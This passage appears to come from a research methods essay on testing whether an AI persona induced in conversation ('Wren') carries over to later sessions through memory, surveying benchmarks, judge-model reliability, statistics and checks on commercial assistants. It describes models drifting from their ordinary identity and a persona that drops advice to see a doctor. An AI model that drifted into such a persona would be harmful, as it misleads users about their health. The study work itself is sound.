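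The recall questions and the situations are separate items, so these figures can't show what happened to any single memory. But another result from the same study supports the same conclusion. Jia and colleagues also tested their own memory system, in which a small model writes an interpretation of the user's needs before the main model answers. It handled 59.03% of the situations and answered 82.58% of the recall questions, which was better on the situations but worse on recall than the condition with the right memories supplied. The characters in that study also had a role to keep up, whereas nobody in the probe session asks the assistant to play Wren, so the share of assistants that read an accurate note about her and act on it may well be lower.

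### Probes that leave Wren out

"Do you remember Wren?" tests recall, but it also changes what it measures, because it supplies the name and implies a shared past. If the memory system searches for relevant notes, "Wren" will match notes that a question about a cough might miss. If the assistant replies "Of course I remember being Wren", it has produced a turn in her character, and its next answer builds on that turn. An agreeable assistant may also say yes with nothing in its memory, much as the models Khadangi and colleagues tested found recurring themes in an earlier conversation that had never taken place. Asking some users' assistants about "Robin", a name nobody used, would show how often this happens.

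The cue-free tasks, such as a request for a pancake recipe or a packing list for a hike, should therefore come first. The question about the cough comes next because it shares a topic with the induction session, followed by an open question about earlier conversations and then a question containing the name. If the researcher can fork the memory store, they can ask each question in its own session, and the order no longer matters.

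A probe can avoid the name and still give Wren away through related words. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Locomo-Plus*, developed a procedure for removing such hints, though they measured whether models take account of what a user revealed earlier, not whether a persona returns. A language model first wrote short exchanges in which a speaker reveals a cause, a state of mind, a goal or a value. In one, the speaker gives up sugary drinks after a cousin's diabetes diagnosis. People then kept only the exchanges worth remembering. Next, a model wrote later remarks by the same speaker, with instructions to avoid the nouns and verbs of the first exchange. In the diabetes example, the speaker says months later that they barely recognise the person who used to grab whatever sounded good.

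Two automatic filters then removed pairs whose halves were too alike. BM25 scores shared words, and a filter based on the MPNet model scores similarity of meaning. People checked that a helpful reply to each remaining remark depended on the earlier exchange. Finally, the researchers inserted the pairs into the long conversations of LoCoMo, placing the two halves a week to several months apart in the story.

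The table compares accuracy on LoCoMo's own questions, which mostly ask for stated facts, with accuracy on the new items.

| Set-up | LoCoMo | LoCoMo-Plus |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, whole history | 71.78% | 26.06% |
| GPT-4o, whole history | 62.99% | 21.05% |
| GPT-4o with A-Mem | 59.64% | 17.20% |
| GPT-4o with Mem0 | 57.24% | 15.80% |
| GPT-4o with SeCom | 57.53% | 14.90% |
| GPT-4o with search, best of three versions | 45.32% | 15.55% |

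Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest of everything tested, and no memory system scored as high as GPT-4o reading the whole history. Retrieval can't explain the failures of the models that read the whole history, because the earlier exchange was in their context.

Some of these failures may be due to tact. In another item, a speaker who was saving for a vintage convertible later remarks that camping trips make them happier than buying things. A friendly reply that doesn't mention the car fails, although many people would reply that way. The judge model is also instructed to accept any answer that "explicitly acknowledges or adapts to" the earlier exchange, so the score doesn't separate reporting a memory from acting on it. Under the same rule, an assistant that says "You used to call me Wren" and one that answers as Wren would both pass. Those are different cells of the table, so a Wren test needs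 a separate mark for each.

Newer memory systems have narrowed the gap, according to their developers. *JustMem* (2026) reports 62.59% on the 401 new items, compared with 31.67% for the strongest rival system. *T-Mem* (2026) reports a score on the new items only 5.45 points below its 80.26% on LoCoMo, and its developers credit most of the gain to associative triggers, which link a memory to situations that don't resemble it in wording. In their tests, closed models that read the whole history still scored about 45 points lower on the new items. Each system was tested by its own developers, so the two papers' figures aren't comparable. If such systems become common, a harmless question about a hike could bring back notes from Wren's session that a similarity search would miss. Off-topic probes would then matter more than they do for a system that searches by wording.

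The two automatic filters would work for Wren too. A researcher could score each probe's similarity to the induction transcript and drop the ones that are too close. The probe also has to leave room for a persona to appear. A request to convert ounces to grams contains no cues, but Wren and the ordinary assistant would answer with the same number.

### Habits instead of facts

In psychology, implicit memory is the influence of past experience on behaviour without deliberate recollection. *ImplicitMemBench* (Qin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) adapts three standard types of implicit memory into 300 short test items for language models. Each item has a learning phase, an interference phase with other material, and a final test that does not mention the learning phase. The items test rules, avoidance and themes, not personas, but the method is the closest available template for a cue-free test of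 Wren.

| Type | Learning | Interference | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procedure | A rule with one to three examples, such as a command that takes its arguments in reverse order | 10 to 15 misleading exchanges on related matters | A new case to which the rule applies |
| Conditioning | Repeated exchanges in which a tool fails whenever the request contains a certain phrase | Two turns on unrelated matters | Another request containing the phrase |
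| Priming | A vivid paragraph on a theme, such as an Arctic expedition | Two turns of neutral technical text | A creative task, such as naming a software library |

For procedures and conditioning, only the first attempt counts. If the model uses the faulty tool, sees the error and then switches, it fails. This rule, like scoring only the first answer in a probe session, separates what the model learned in the learning phase from what it works out during the test.

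In the priming tests, each vivid paragraph has a control version on a dull subject, such as the dimensions of shipping containers. The interference and the creative task are the same in both versions, and a judge model scores how much of the theme appears only in the answer that followed the vivid text. The equivalent for Wren would be an evening with her and an ordinary evening, each followed by the same request for a recipe. Because the score can't fall below zero, pairs of answers that differ only by chance will still average slightly above zero. Comparing pairs of answers from the ordinary condition would measure that chance average.

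DeepSeek-R1 had the highest overall score of the 17 models at 65.3%, followed by Qwen3-32B at 64.1% and GPT-5 at 63.0%. Five doctoral students in computer science scored 100%. All the models date from 2025 or earlier.

The overall score understates most models' performance because it averages two accuracy rates with a priming score, which is not an accuracy rate. On the priming scale, 45 to 60 means strong influence. Every model scored between 42 and 52, and treating those scores as percentages correct lowers the total for all but the two weakest models. On the two accuracy measures alone, DeepSeek-R1 averages 73%. The students' 100% for priming can't come from the same scale, whose highest band ends at 95, so the gap between people and models on priming is uncertain.

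Models learned to prefer something, such as a particular folder, in 75.0% of cases, but learned to refrain from something in only 17.6%. They avoided jargon after a user had shown confusion about 4% of the time. If the same asymmetry applies to personas, Wren's name and warmth would carry over more easily than her habit of leaving out the advice to see a doctor, because that habit requires the model to suppress something it does by default. Nobody has tested this, and the asymmetry could also come from the particular tasks.

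The learning, interference and test phases all take place within a single context of about 500 tokens, with no session boundary, so the model can read the learning text throughout. A failure therefore shows that the model didn't apply the text, not that it had forgotten it. Lengthening the interference from about 200 to 500 tokens lowered average accuracy on procedures from 58.4% to 50.1%. Extending it to 2,000 tokens, which is still far less than two days of other conversations, made almost no further difference (49.5%).

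Adding a memory system gave no consistent gain. The overall scores of three agents with memory differed from those of the models they run on by −2.1, +3.9 and +2.3 points. These small averages combine large gains and losses. One agent, MEM1, raised the conditioning score from 35.7% to 63.0% but lowered the procedures score from 50.7% to 27.0%.

In another test, the researchers wrote the key information into Mem0 by hand, so that extraction could not fail. DeepSeek-R1 gained 8.8 points overall, nearly all from priming, which rose from 49.9 to 75.4. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, gained 12.5 points, mostly from conditioning, while its priming score fell from 44.1 to 30.0. Because storing the theme as a note made one model's answers more thematic and the other's less so, a note about Wren that changes one model's manner may not have the same effect on another's.

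### An agent that talked about Paul

Fraile Navarro's study of Paul contains the clearest published case of an agent that could report a persona without enacting it. The study measured the loss of an assigned persona within one continuing conversation. In February 2026, Paul answered an ordinary greeting by referring to Paul as somebody else. It also said it could not reach its user on Discord, the chat service that had just delivered the greeting.

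The persona failures depended on the software fault described earlier. All 37 failures in the main experiment came from sessions in which later turns lacked the persona text. When the system prompt contained that text on every turn, 46 probes produced no failures, even with the original incident replayed word for word. This contradicted Fraile Navarro's initial suspicion that the automated check-ins had worn the persona down by filling the conversation with mechanical exchanges.

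A session failed if the agent repeated the code it used to acknowledge check-ins, failed to recognise that a person was writing on Discord, or treated Paul as someone else. Without the persona text, all 10 sessions with a single check-in failed. Further check-ins did not make failure more likely, but they changed the agent's replies. Half the replies after a single check-in contained only the code. After 15 check-ins, none did, and the agent instead explained at more length that the message was not for it.

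Restoring the persona text reversed the effect. All 10 sessions that regained the text for the probe turn continued as Paul, and in five conversations where the text was first missing and then restored, the agent went from speaking about Paul to speaking as him. The conversation history included Paul throughout, so the agent could describe him whether or not it was speaking as him. After the persona-rich conversations described earlier, the history was also enough to sustain the persona.

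### Normal conversation without the persona

In the original incident, the user corrected the agent ("I'm reading you on Discord, mate") and the agent seemed to recover. Fraile Navarro sent the same correction in the experiment, and ordinary conversation returned in 13 of the 37 affected sessions. In one of the others, the agent insisted it was still looking at a conversation between the user and Paul.

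Even among the recovered agents, most had not gone back to being Paul. The earlier counts of agents that answered as Paul (1 of 18, against 17 of 17 controls) come from a coding scheme that Fraile Navarro chose after seeing the replies. Under the scheme fixed in advance, the counts were 0 of 18 and 15 of 17.

The controls' replies were hard to classify under the original scheme because they tended to say that they were Paul and then mention the underlying model. A second scheme counted only replies that claimed to be Paul without naming the model, and it found none in either group. The final scheme classifies replies by which identity speaks in the first person, and three model coders agreed on every reply. The difference between the groups is large under the first and last schemes, so the choice between those two doesn't affect the conclusion. The same ambiguity would arise for Wren. "I'm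 Wren, running on Claude" enacts the persona, while "I'm Claude, though you've called me Wren" only reports it.

In another variation, the user's message didn't address the agent as Paul. None of the 10 agents visibly treated Paul as somebody else, and the conversation looked normal, but all 10 said they were Claude when asked directly. Using the name had therefore exposed a change that was already there. With Wren, a name in the probe might instead create the behaviour the researcher is looking for, so the cue-free tasks have to come before any question about identity. Those tasks alone could also mislead, since an assistant can be warm and helpful under either name.

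These results come from one model in one software set-up, and the Paul persona was not induced through conversation. The check-ins came in quick succession, so the results provide little evidence about gaps of days. The persona text was also far longer than a typical memory note, and the roughly 17,000 characters that disappeared from the system prompt included instructions for check-ins and messaging as well as the persona. A memory system that put one sentence about Wren in the system prompt might influence the model much less.

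### What stored text has to do

The persona-rich conversation may have sustained Paul through what the model computes while processing its own turns. At every position in the text, the model computes vectors (its activations) and caches them for use at later positions. The preliminary Aura experiment in *Where is the Mind?*, which concerns how a persona is maintained within one conversation, edited these vectors.

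In the conversation, the open model Qwen 3 32B had drifted into Aura, a persona that claims to be conscious. The edit shifted the vectors at the assistant's turns by about 15% in 16 of the model's layers, along a direction in which the ordinary assistant differs from other characters. The experimenters then asked "who are you?" ten times with and without the edit. The model called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time without the edit and a "language model" every time with it. On 12 further questions about experience, safety and the ethics of AI, a judge model scored the answers from 0 (fully the ordinary assistant) to 9 (fully Aura). The edit lowered the average score from 5.5 to 2.1.

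The result comes from one model and one conversation. The score did not fall to zero, so the unchanged wording may have preserved part of the Aura persona, or the edit may have been too weak to remove it.

A new session starts without the vectors the model computed in the earlier one. The same model can compute nearly identical vectors by rereading the same transcript, and services often do this when a conversation moves between servers. A memory system that returned Wren's session as conversation turns could therefore let the model rebuild much of what it had computed as Wren. If the system returns a note instead, the model has no assistant turns to reread. It may still read about Wren, but her character has to come from the meaning of the note, not from anything the model computed while speaking as her.

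A memory note can carry a persona into a later session in several ways. An instruction such as "Answer as Wren" would work even if the note left out when the name arose, so the assistant might act as Wren but be unable to describe the earlier session. A record such as "The assistant adopted the name Wren" supports recall, but the model has to infer that it should still use the name. Quoted lines of Wren's speech give the model a manner to imitate, although the model reads them as material about a past conversation and not as its own turns.

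The wording of an extraction prompt affects which of these the store contains. The memory prompt printed in *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalised models over repeated sessions, specifies detailed information about the user and "just a factual, neutral summary" of the conversation. That prompt would most likely turn Wren's evening into a record that lost her tone, even if it kept her name. The assistant would then probably be able to report Wren without acting as her.

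Whatever the note contains, the same mechanism could strengthen a trace of Wren in the first answer over the rest of a probe session, while an ordinary first answer would make later answers less like Wren. This is an inference from the Aura experiment. A researcher could test it by writing the first answer in each style and comparing the second answers.

Stored text can apparently sustain an assigned persona through context resets and model changes when a system is designed for it. In *A Heterogeneous Temporal Memory Governance Framework for Long-Term LLM Persona Consistency*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) distinguish remembering a persona from behaving like it. Their system keeps past dialogue verbatim and gives the model retrieved passages in date order. They cleared the context at intervals, switched the underlying model and added 5.1 million characters of irrelevant text. They report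 that the persona stayed fairly consistent across several general-purpose models, while models built for role-play became theatrical. Since a new model can't reuse the old one's cached activations, any continuity across the switch must have come from the text.

The evidence comes from the researchers' own logs and manual review. The review raised accuracy in one recall test from 54% under the automatic rules to 100%, and in a noisier test from 44% to 80%. The automatic rules may well have been too strict, as the researchers argue, but judging whether a persona feels the same gives a reviewer even more discretion. Their system was also built to preserve a character, while Wren would depend on an extractor that nobody designed to keep her.

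## Scoring the persona

If reviewers are asked only whether a later session feels like Wren, they can disagree and neither can show that the other is wrong. A test therefore needs a scoring rule that someone else could apply to the same answers. Researchers have used six kinds of instrument on related questions, but none would measure every part of Wren.

| Instrument | Example for Wren | What it can miss |
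|---|---|---|
| Questions about the self | "Do you ever get tired?" | A persona that shows only in ordinary tasks |
| Opinion questions | "Are doctors overcautious? Answer from 0 to 100." | Name, tone, claimed feelings, and whether the assistant acts on the opinion |
| Tasks that need an action | The assistant can book an appointment or set a reminder to wait a week | Tone, and the reason for the choice |
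| Judge-model rubric | A judge grades each answer from 0 to 3 for likeness to Wren | Anything the rubric leaves out |
| Word counts | How often "I feel" appears | Wren's views in ordinary wording |
| Text-embedding distance | How far an answer is from the ordinary assistant's answer | Whether the change is towards Wren or towards something else |

Questions and tasks draw out an answer, while rubrics, word counts and embeddings grade one, so most tests need some of both.

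### Drift within long coding sessions

*ContextEcho* combines several of these instruments, but it measures persona drift within a single session, not carryover between sessions. The researchers collected 57 coding-agent sessions (32 from Anthropic's Claude Code and 25 from OpenAI's Codex CLI) from 29 donors. The sessions ranged from 28 to 2,484 user turns. They cut each session at several points, gave a model the conversation up to the cut, and asked it a probe question in a forked copy of the conversation. In the control condition, the model received meaningless filler with the same length and turn structure.

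There are 25 probes, including "Who are you?", "Are we friends?" and "What's your favorite programming language and why?" A judge model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, saw only the question and the answer and graded each answer from 3 (fully the ordinary assistant) to 0 (drifted). On the programming language question, an answer that began by saying the model doesn't have preferences the way humans do got a 3, while one that simply chose Python and praised its instant feedback got a 0. The rubric therefore measures whether a model speaks as though it has tastes and experiences, as Wren does and many other characters would.

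The drift gap at cut $t$ is the average difference between the two conditions,

$$\Delta(t) = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P}\Big[\bar J^{\,\text{filler}}_{t,p} - \bar J^{\,\text{real}}_{t,p}\Big],$$

where $P$ is the set of probes and $\bar J$ the average grade for a probe. A positive gap means that the model sounded less like the ordinary assistant after the real session. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, averaged 2.23 after filler and 1.40 after the real session, a gap of 0.83.

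The researchers tested 23 models on one Claude Code session of 1,242 user turns, using the five probes about coding. The gap was at least 0.30 for 17 of the models. It ranged from −0.15 for Command R7B to 1.00 for Kimi K2.6, although they tested Kimi at only one cut and the others at 12. With all 25 probes, the gap was smaller for 22 of the 23 models. Claude had written the assistant's turns, so the models from other companies were continuing another model's transcript.

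A gap near zero can mean that the persona didn't carry over or that the model already scored high without it. Claude Opus 4.1 averaged 0.88 after filler and 0.93 after the real session, so it expressed preferences freely in both conditions and had little room to drift. A model that talks about its feelings in every session would also show little gap on a Wren scale.

Most importantly for carryover, the gap does not depend on the particular session. When the researchers replaced the real history with an unrelated real session on Claude Sonnet 5, the grades changed by only 0.013 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. Shuffling the real session made about as little difference. Real coding work shifts the model almost regardless of whose work it is, so a researcher who compared Wren's transcript only with filler would attribute to Wren an effect that any real conversation would have had.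 The size of the gap also depends on the control. It was 0.200 against one filler reference and 0.684 against an empty context.

When a session outgrows the context, coding agents replace older turns with a summary, which is called compaction. Across 169 compactions, the gap changed by −0.03 on average (95% interval −0.074 to +0.019). The researchers had decided beforehand to treat any change within ±0.08 as negligible, so they concluded that compaction neither resets nor amplifies drift. But the average gap for the model in this analysis, Claude Sonnet 5, was only 0.165, so the interval is consistent with compaction removing almost half of it on average.

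Compaction could also have restored the ordinary assistant temporarily without the probes detecting it. In the session used for the 23 models, the next probe came 100 messages after each compaction, and drift can set in faster than that. In a separate experiment near the start of that session, Claude Sonnet 4.6's gap rose from 0.04 at the fifth message to 0.68 at the twenty-fifth. A new session that starts from a memory note doesn't have those 100 messages, so this result provides little evidence about whether Wren would persist after the summary.

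### Which questions show a change

Among six models with strong drift, the gap varied widely by type of question. It was 0.09 for identity questions such as "What is your name?", about 0.4 for questions about experiences and preferences, 0.61 for the coding questions, and 0.63 for questions about the relationship with the user. An assistant can therefore give its usual name even when its manner has changed a good deal. Answers to identity questions can also be hard to classify, as Fraile Navarro found with the agent Paul.

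Averaging all traits into one score can hide carryover that affects only some of them. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, found a similar problem when measuring how further training on subtly harmful advice changes a model's tendencies. In a preliminary run, two of the seven tendencies clearly changed, but the overall score did not. Although that training changes the model's parameters and so does not test carryover between sessions, the same averaging problem applies. A researcher should therefore score the probe session trait by trait, as in the induction session.

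Kaplan also found that step-by-step reasoning can hide a change in the model. With reasoning on, the model gave nearly normal answers after most of the harmful training, but with reasoning off, its answers shifted steadily as the harmful share grew. Nobody has checked whether reasoning also suppresses a persona that arrives through memory, so it would be sensible to run the probes with reasoning on and off.

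### When two judges disagree

To see how far the grades depended on the judge, the *ContextEcho* researchers had GPT-5 grade 190 of the answers as well. The two judges gave the same grade 61.1% of the time and were within one point of each other 93.7% of the time. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that allows for chance, was 0.42. Its formula is

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected if each judge had handed out its grades at random in the same proportions. With $p_o = 0.611$ and $\kappa = 0.42$, $p_e$ must be about 0.33. Chance alone would have produced matching grades a third of the time, and the judges covered 42% of the distance from there to perfect agreement.

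This form of kappa treats grades of 2 and 3 as just as large a disagreement as grades of 0 and 3. Spearman's $\rho$, which was 0.75, compares the order in which the judges rank the answers, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. If one judge were always one point stricter than the other, kappa would fall and $\rho$ would not change. Here the judges largely agreed on which answers sounded more like the ordinary assistant, but agreed much less on the exact grade. Two published answers show why, since both open with the same disclaimer about having no personal preferences and then praise Python, yet one was graded 3 and the other 2.

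The average gap across the 57 sessions was even less reliable. It ranged from −0.116 to +0.166 among five judges from different model families, so whether Claude Sonnet 5 drifted at all depended on the judge. All five judges scored Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 as drifting more than Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8. A result such as "Wren scored 1.4" therefore means little without the judge's name and the control group's score.

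Kaplan argues that a judge's biases cancel in a comparison as long as they are the same on both sides, but they can differ. *SPASM* (Luo and Laban, 2026) studied echoing, in which one of two conversing models abandons its assigned role and takes on its partner's. It compared the usual way of presenting the conversation history with one that labels every turn as the model's own or its partner's. For one pairing of models, the judge model found echoing in 64% of conversations with the usual format and 24% with the new one. Human graders found it in 63% and 0%. Because the judge raised false alarms with the new format, it measured an improvement of 40 points instead of 63. Human graders should therefore check a sample of answers from the Wren group and another from the neutral group, because one pooled accuracy figure would hide a difference in the judge's accuracy between them.

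Agreement between judges also does not correct for a small sample. In the first audit, with five answers per condition, both judges gave DeepSeek V3 a gap of −1.00, but they had graded the same few unrepresentative answers. When the researchers repeated the test with 125 answers per condition, the gaps were +0.44 and +0.54, though the repeat was not quite exact because they had to use a different hosting service.

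### Counting words and checking formats

*ContextEcho* also measured features that need no judge. A program counted hedging phrases ("as an AI"), expressive phrases ("I love"), dashes and paragraph breaks, and recorded each answer's length and whether it named a specific favourite. The judge had graded some answers as drifted, and the combination of features that varied most from answer to answer separated these from the others. This is weaker confirmation of the judge's grades than it looks, because the phrase lists contain much of what the rubric asks the judge to notice.

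Simple phrase lists also score some replies wrongly. "I'm not" counts as hedging and "I think" as expressive, so "I'm not worried about your cough, I think it will pass" would score on both. A reply that left out the advice to see a doctor but used no listed phrase would score on neither, even though that omission could do the user the most harm.

Another check is to ask the model for a single command with no introduction or formatting, then use a short program to test whether it complied. Four Anthropic models broke this rule more often after real sessions than after filler, by 17.5 to 52.9 percentage points. One of them was Opus 4.1, the model with no drift gap, whose answers were also typically seven to ten times as long after a real session. Its grades may already have been too low for a change to show on the rubric. The format check may also measure something other than persona, such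 as a habit of explaining commands that the model picked up from the session.

### Saying one thing and doing another

Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, scored stated beliefs and behaviour separately. A model might, for instance, say it supports veganism and then book a steakhouse. They assigned no persona and measured changes of stance within one context. Each model answered a question, then debated, read or did research, and then answered the question again. To measure stated belief, they asked the model to choose between two opposing statements or rate its agreement from 0 to 100. To measure behaviour, they gave it a task in which each available action implied a stance, and another model decided which stance the action reflected.

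In the debate and persuasion conditions, another model argued the opposite side of a safety question or moral dilemma for ten rounds. In the reading condition, the tested model read up to 80,000 words by political or historical figures, and in the research condition it looked for material itself. The questions for reading and research came from political surveys. In each cell of the table, the first figure is the percentage of stated beliefs that changed, and the second is the percentage of actions that changed.

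| Model | Debate | Persuasion | Reading | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 / 40.6 | 72.7 / 43.3 | 13.5 / 10.1 | 1.7 / 9.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9 / 40.0 | 27.2 / 37.8 | 18.4 / 17.8 | 10.6 / 14.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4 / 17.8 | 24.4 / 19.4 | 6.7 / 15.6 | 5.3 / 10.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4 / 23.9 | 37.8 / 25.0 | 12.2 / 9.1 | 10.1 / 8.1 |
| Grok 4 | – | – | 27.2 / 23.3 | 10.8 / 24.7 |
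| Gemini 2.5 Pro | – | – | 13.0 / 25.6 | 9.5 / 23.6 |

After a debate, GPT-5 changed what it said more often than what it did, and Claude Sonnet 4 did the opposite. Asking only for opinions would therefore overstate the practical effect on GPT-5 and understate it on Claude. In the tests on these two models, stated beliefs moved in the first few rounds and then levelled off, while actions kept changing. After a short induction, an assistant might therefore say that doctors are overcautious but still book a doctor's appointment.

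Some of these changes would have happened without any debate or reading, and the table doesn't subtract them. The action figures look the most doubtful. Grok 4's stated beliefs changed much more often after reading than after research (27.2% against 10.8%), but its actions changed equally often after both. GPT-5 and Gemini show a similar pattern. Asking for the same action twice with nothing in between would show how much of the 10% to 25% change in actions is noise.

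The 0-to-100 ratings can also make noise look like persuasion. Geng and colleagues count a move away from the model's initial side as positive, whichever side that was. Suppose a model has no settled view and its ratings vary around 50. If it starts at 40, the next rating will probably be higher, and if it starts at 60, the next will probably be lower. Both moves count as persuasion, so the average is positive even when the context has no effect. With Wren the direction is known in advance, so the researcher can score movement towards "doctors are overcautious" as positive and movement away from it as negative. The noise will then cancel.

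### Reasoning and text without a right answer

Wren might change the considerations behind an answer without changing its conclusion. *SYMBOLICDRIFT* (2026) offers a way to measure this on questions with no correct answer, by comparing a model's reasoning with and without one irrelevant line about the user. Across four models and 13 kinds of user attribute, adding the line made the difference in reasoning 20% to 80% larger than each model's noise floor, the difference that appears when nothing relevant has changed.

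Fang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *DRIFTLENS*, set out a very similar method in detail. They chose 422 questions that call for a trade-off and should have the same answer whoever asks. A labelling model assigns each step of the reasoning to one of 11 kinds of value, grouped as social, practical, protective and personal. Dynamic time warping then finds the cheapest way to line up the two sequences of labels. In the main experiments the drift score is

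$$\sigma = \frac{1}{\max(n,m)}\;\min_{\pi}\sum_{(i,j)\in\pi}\mathbf{1}[v_i \neq u_j],$$

where $v_1,\dots,v_n$ are the labels without memory, $u_1,\dots,u_m$ the labels with it, and $\pi$ a way of pairing them that keeps both in order. Each mismatched pair costs one.

In an invented case that uses only the four groups, the assistant without memory considers what might be dangerous about the cough and how long it has lasted, then suggests a time to call the surgery. The labels are protective, protective, practical. With a note about Wren in memory, it considers the danger, says the user knows their own body, and adds that waiting rooms are miserable. The labels become protective, personal, personal. The best alignment has two mismatches, so the score is 2/3. If the assistant had given the original three reasons in Wren's affectionate voice, the score would be zero.

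Fang and colleagues tested the measure with a negative and a positive control. Adding meaningless filler, spaces or punctuation raised the score by 11.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 2.0% for Qwen3-4B, neither of which was statistically significant. Disclosing a major life event, such as a bereavement, raised it by 77.8% for Claude and 23.2% for Qwen. A Wren test could use the same two controls, but replace the life event with a system prompt that tells the model to be Wren. If the measure can't detect Wren under that prompt, it can't be expected to detect her when she comes from a note in memory.

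In both studies, the researchers put information about the user in the prompt and measured its effect. There was no earlier session, and the assistant had no persona to keep. The score also does not measure the direction of a change, so it would not distinguish an assistant that had become more like Wren from one that had become unusually cautious.

Text embeddings have the same limitation. An embedding model turns a text into a vector, and Luo and Laban measured how far a simulated speaker had drifted from its assigned persona as

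$$\text{drift} = 1 - \cos\big(E(A_0),\,E(A_t)\big),$$

where $A_0$ is its answer to a question before the conversation, $A_t$ its answer to the same question at turn $t$, and $E$ the embedding model. The measure is cheap and needs no rubric, but the numbers are hard to interpret. Luo and Laban's largest improvement was a reduction of 0.042, which means little until one knows how much the distance varies between conversations. "See a doctor this week" and "No need to see a doctor this week" share a topic and most of their words, so their vectors may be close together although the advice is opposite. A Wren test could give the measure a direction by comparing each answer with two sets of reference answers, one by Wren and one by the ordinary assistant, and recording which is closer.

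### What counts as one observation

The unit of observation is the induction session, not the single answer, because all the answers that follow one induction share its stored notes. Kaplan similarly counts six wordings of one question as one observation, because the model's answers to them are correlated.

Extra answers still help a little. If $\sigma_b^2$ is the variance between inductions and $\sigma_w^2$ the variance between answers within one induction, the average over $n$ inductions with $k$ answers each has variance

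$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\sigma_b^2 + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{k}\right).$$

Suppose the variance between inductions and the variance between answers within an induction both equal 1. With 20 inductions and one answer each, the variance of the average is 0.1. Asking ten questions after each induction adds 180 answers and lowers it to 0.055. Running 20 more inductions with Wren instead, each followed by one answer, lowers it slightly further, to 0.05.

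To put an interval around the difference between two groups, the researcher can use a bootstrap, which draws whole inductions at random with replacement, recalculates the difference, and repeats this thousands of times. Fang and colleagues similarly resample whole questions. The interval reflects only the variation among the units resampled. In its 23-model comparison, *ContextEcho* resamples the 12 cuts within one session, so its intervals describe the uncertainty about that session and not about coding sessions in general. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the gap was 0.63 in that session and 0.37 and 0.62 in two others.

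The questions are a sample too. Inducing the persona a hundred times and asking the same question about a cough each time gives a precise result for that question, but doesn't show whether Wren would play down a rash. A test of her attitude to medicine needs several questions, and the analysis should allow for variation among questions as well as among inductions.

Repeated samples of the same answer also allow a null test. Kaplan compares two independent sets of answers from the same unchanged model, where the difference should be zero. For Wren, the researcher could compare two neutral groups with each other before comparing either with the induced group. Having the judge grade some answers twice then separates the judge's inconsistency from the model's. In Kaplan's tests, most of the noise came from the model, so asking more questions improved precision more than a better judge would have.

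### What a null result allows

Suppose a researcher runs 20 inductions, sends one probe after each, and never sees Wren. If the true rate of carryover were $p$ and the sessions were independent, the chance of 20 empty results would be $(1-p)^{20}$. The largest rate that would still produce this result at least 5% of the time satisfies

$$(1-p)^{20} = 0.05, \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/20} \approx 0.139.$$

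If a persona carries over in none of 20 sessions, the one-sided 95% upper bound on the true carryover rate is about 14%. Lowering the bound to 5% takes 59 sessions without a carryover, and lowering it to 1% takes 299.

The bound depends on how many independent inductions there were. Two inductions with ten probes each would also give 20 empty results, but if the probes after each induction always give the same result, the bound is $1 - 0.05^{1/2}$, or about 78%. The bound also depends on how many inductions succeeded. If the assistant became Wren in only eight of the 20 sessions, 14% is the bound for all attempts to induce her, and the bound for the eight that succeeded is about 31%. A judge that recognises Wren only 80% of the time raises the original 14% to about 17%.

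The calculation assumes that no assistant scores as Wren by accident. If some do after a neutral session, the result is a difference between two groups, and even a difference of zero has an interval. If 15 of 100 assistants act like Wren after a neutral session and 15 of 100 do so after the induction, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −10 to +10 points. This rules out the 25-point carryover in the earlier invented example, but not a carryover of 8 points. Before running the test, the researcher should decide how large a difference would matter, as *ContextEcho* did for compaction, and claim an absence of carryover only if the whole interval is smaller than that.

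## Testing commercial assistants from outside

A researcher who runs the memory system can read the stored memories and log the text that reaches the model. An outside tester with an ordinary ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini account sees only their own messages, the assistant's answers and whatever the company shows in the settings, and has to infer the rest.

The stored text is the easiest part to check, at least for Claude. Anthropic says that Claude's settings list everything it remembers, by topic, so a tester can read the topics after the induction session. ChatGPT offers a memory summary, which OpenAI describes as a high-level view that may omit details, so the induced persona may still be in memory even if the summary doesn't mention it.

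Finding out what the model received with a particular question is harder. In May 2026 OpenAI added a control that lists some of the context behind a personalised answer, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026). OpenAI warns that the list may not include every factor. A link to Wren's session under the answer about the cough would therefore be good evidence that the session contributed, but a missing link would prove little.

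Testers may not know which model they are testing. Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026) audited chatbots' shopping advice in *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* and found that ChatGPT does not tell logged-out users which model is answering. When they asked, it named GPT-5.6-luna, but they could not verify this. OpenAI also sends some sensitive conversations to a different model, so an evening in which Wren talks about her feelings might not run on the same model as a neutral one.

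Finally, the product changes while the test is running. In January 2026 OpenAI improved ChatGPT's ability to find details in past chats, as Tom's Guide reported in *ChatGPT’s improved memory makes it feel way more personal*. OpenAI added the source list in May and a new memory architecture in June, and Anthropic replaced Claude's memory system in August. The companies may also have made changes that they did not announce.

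### What each control switches off

Both companies let users turn memory off, but their controls differ in ways that matter for a baseline. The table summarises the companies' help pages as of the second half of 2026.

| Control | Uses existing memory | Adds to memory | Complication |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, memory off in settings | No | No, but chats left in the history can feed memory once it is on again | Limited safety context still applies |
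| ChatGPT, temporary chat, "Personalized" | Yes | No | Also uses custom instructions and plugins |
| ChatGPT, temporary chat, "Unpersonalized" | No | No | Also drops custom instructions and plugins; limited safety context still applies |
| Claude, memory paused | No | No, even after the user unpauses it | Search of past chats has its own switch |
| Claude, memory off for one chat | No | No | Claude can still find the chat by searching from another one |
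| Claude, incognito chat | No | No | Personal preferences and styles still apply |

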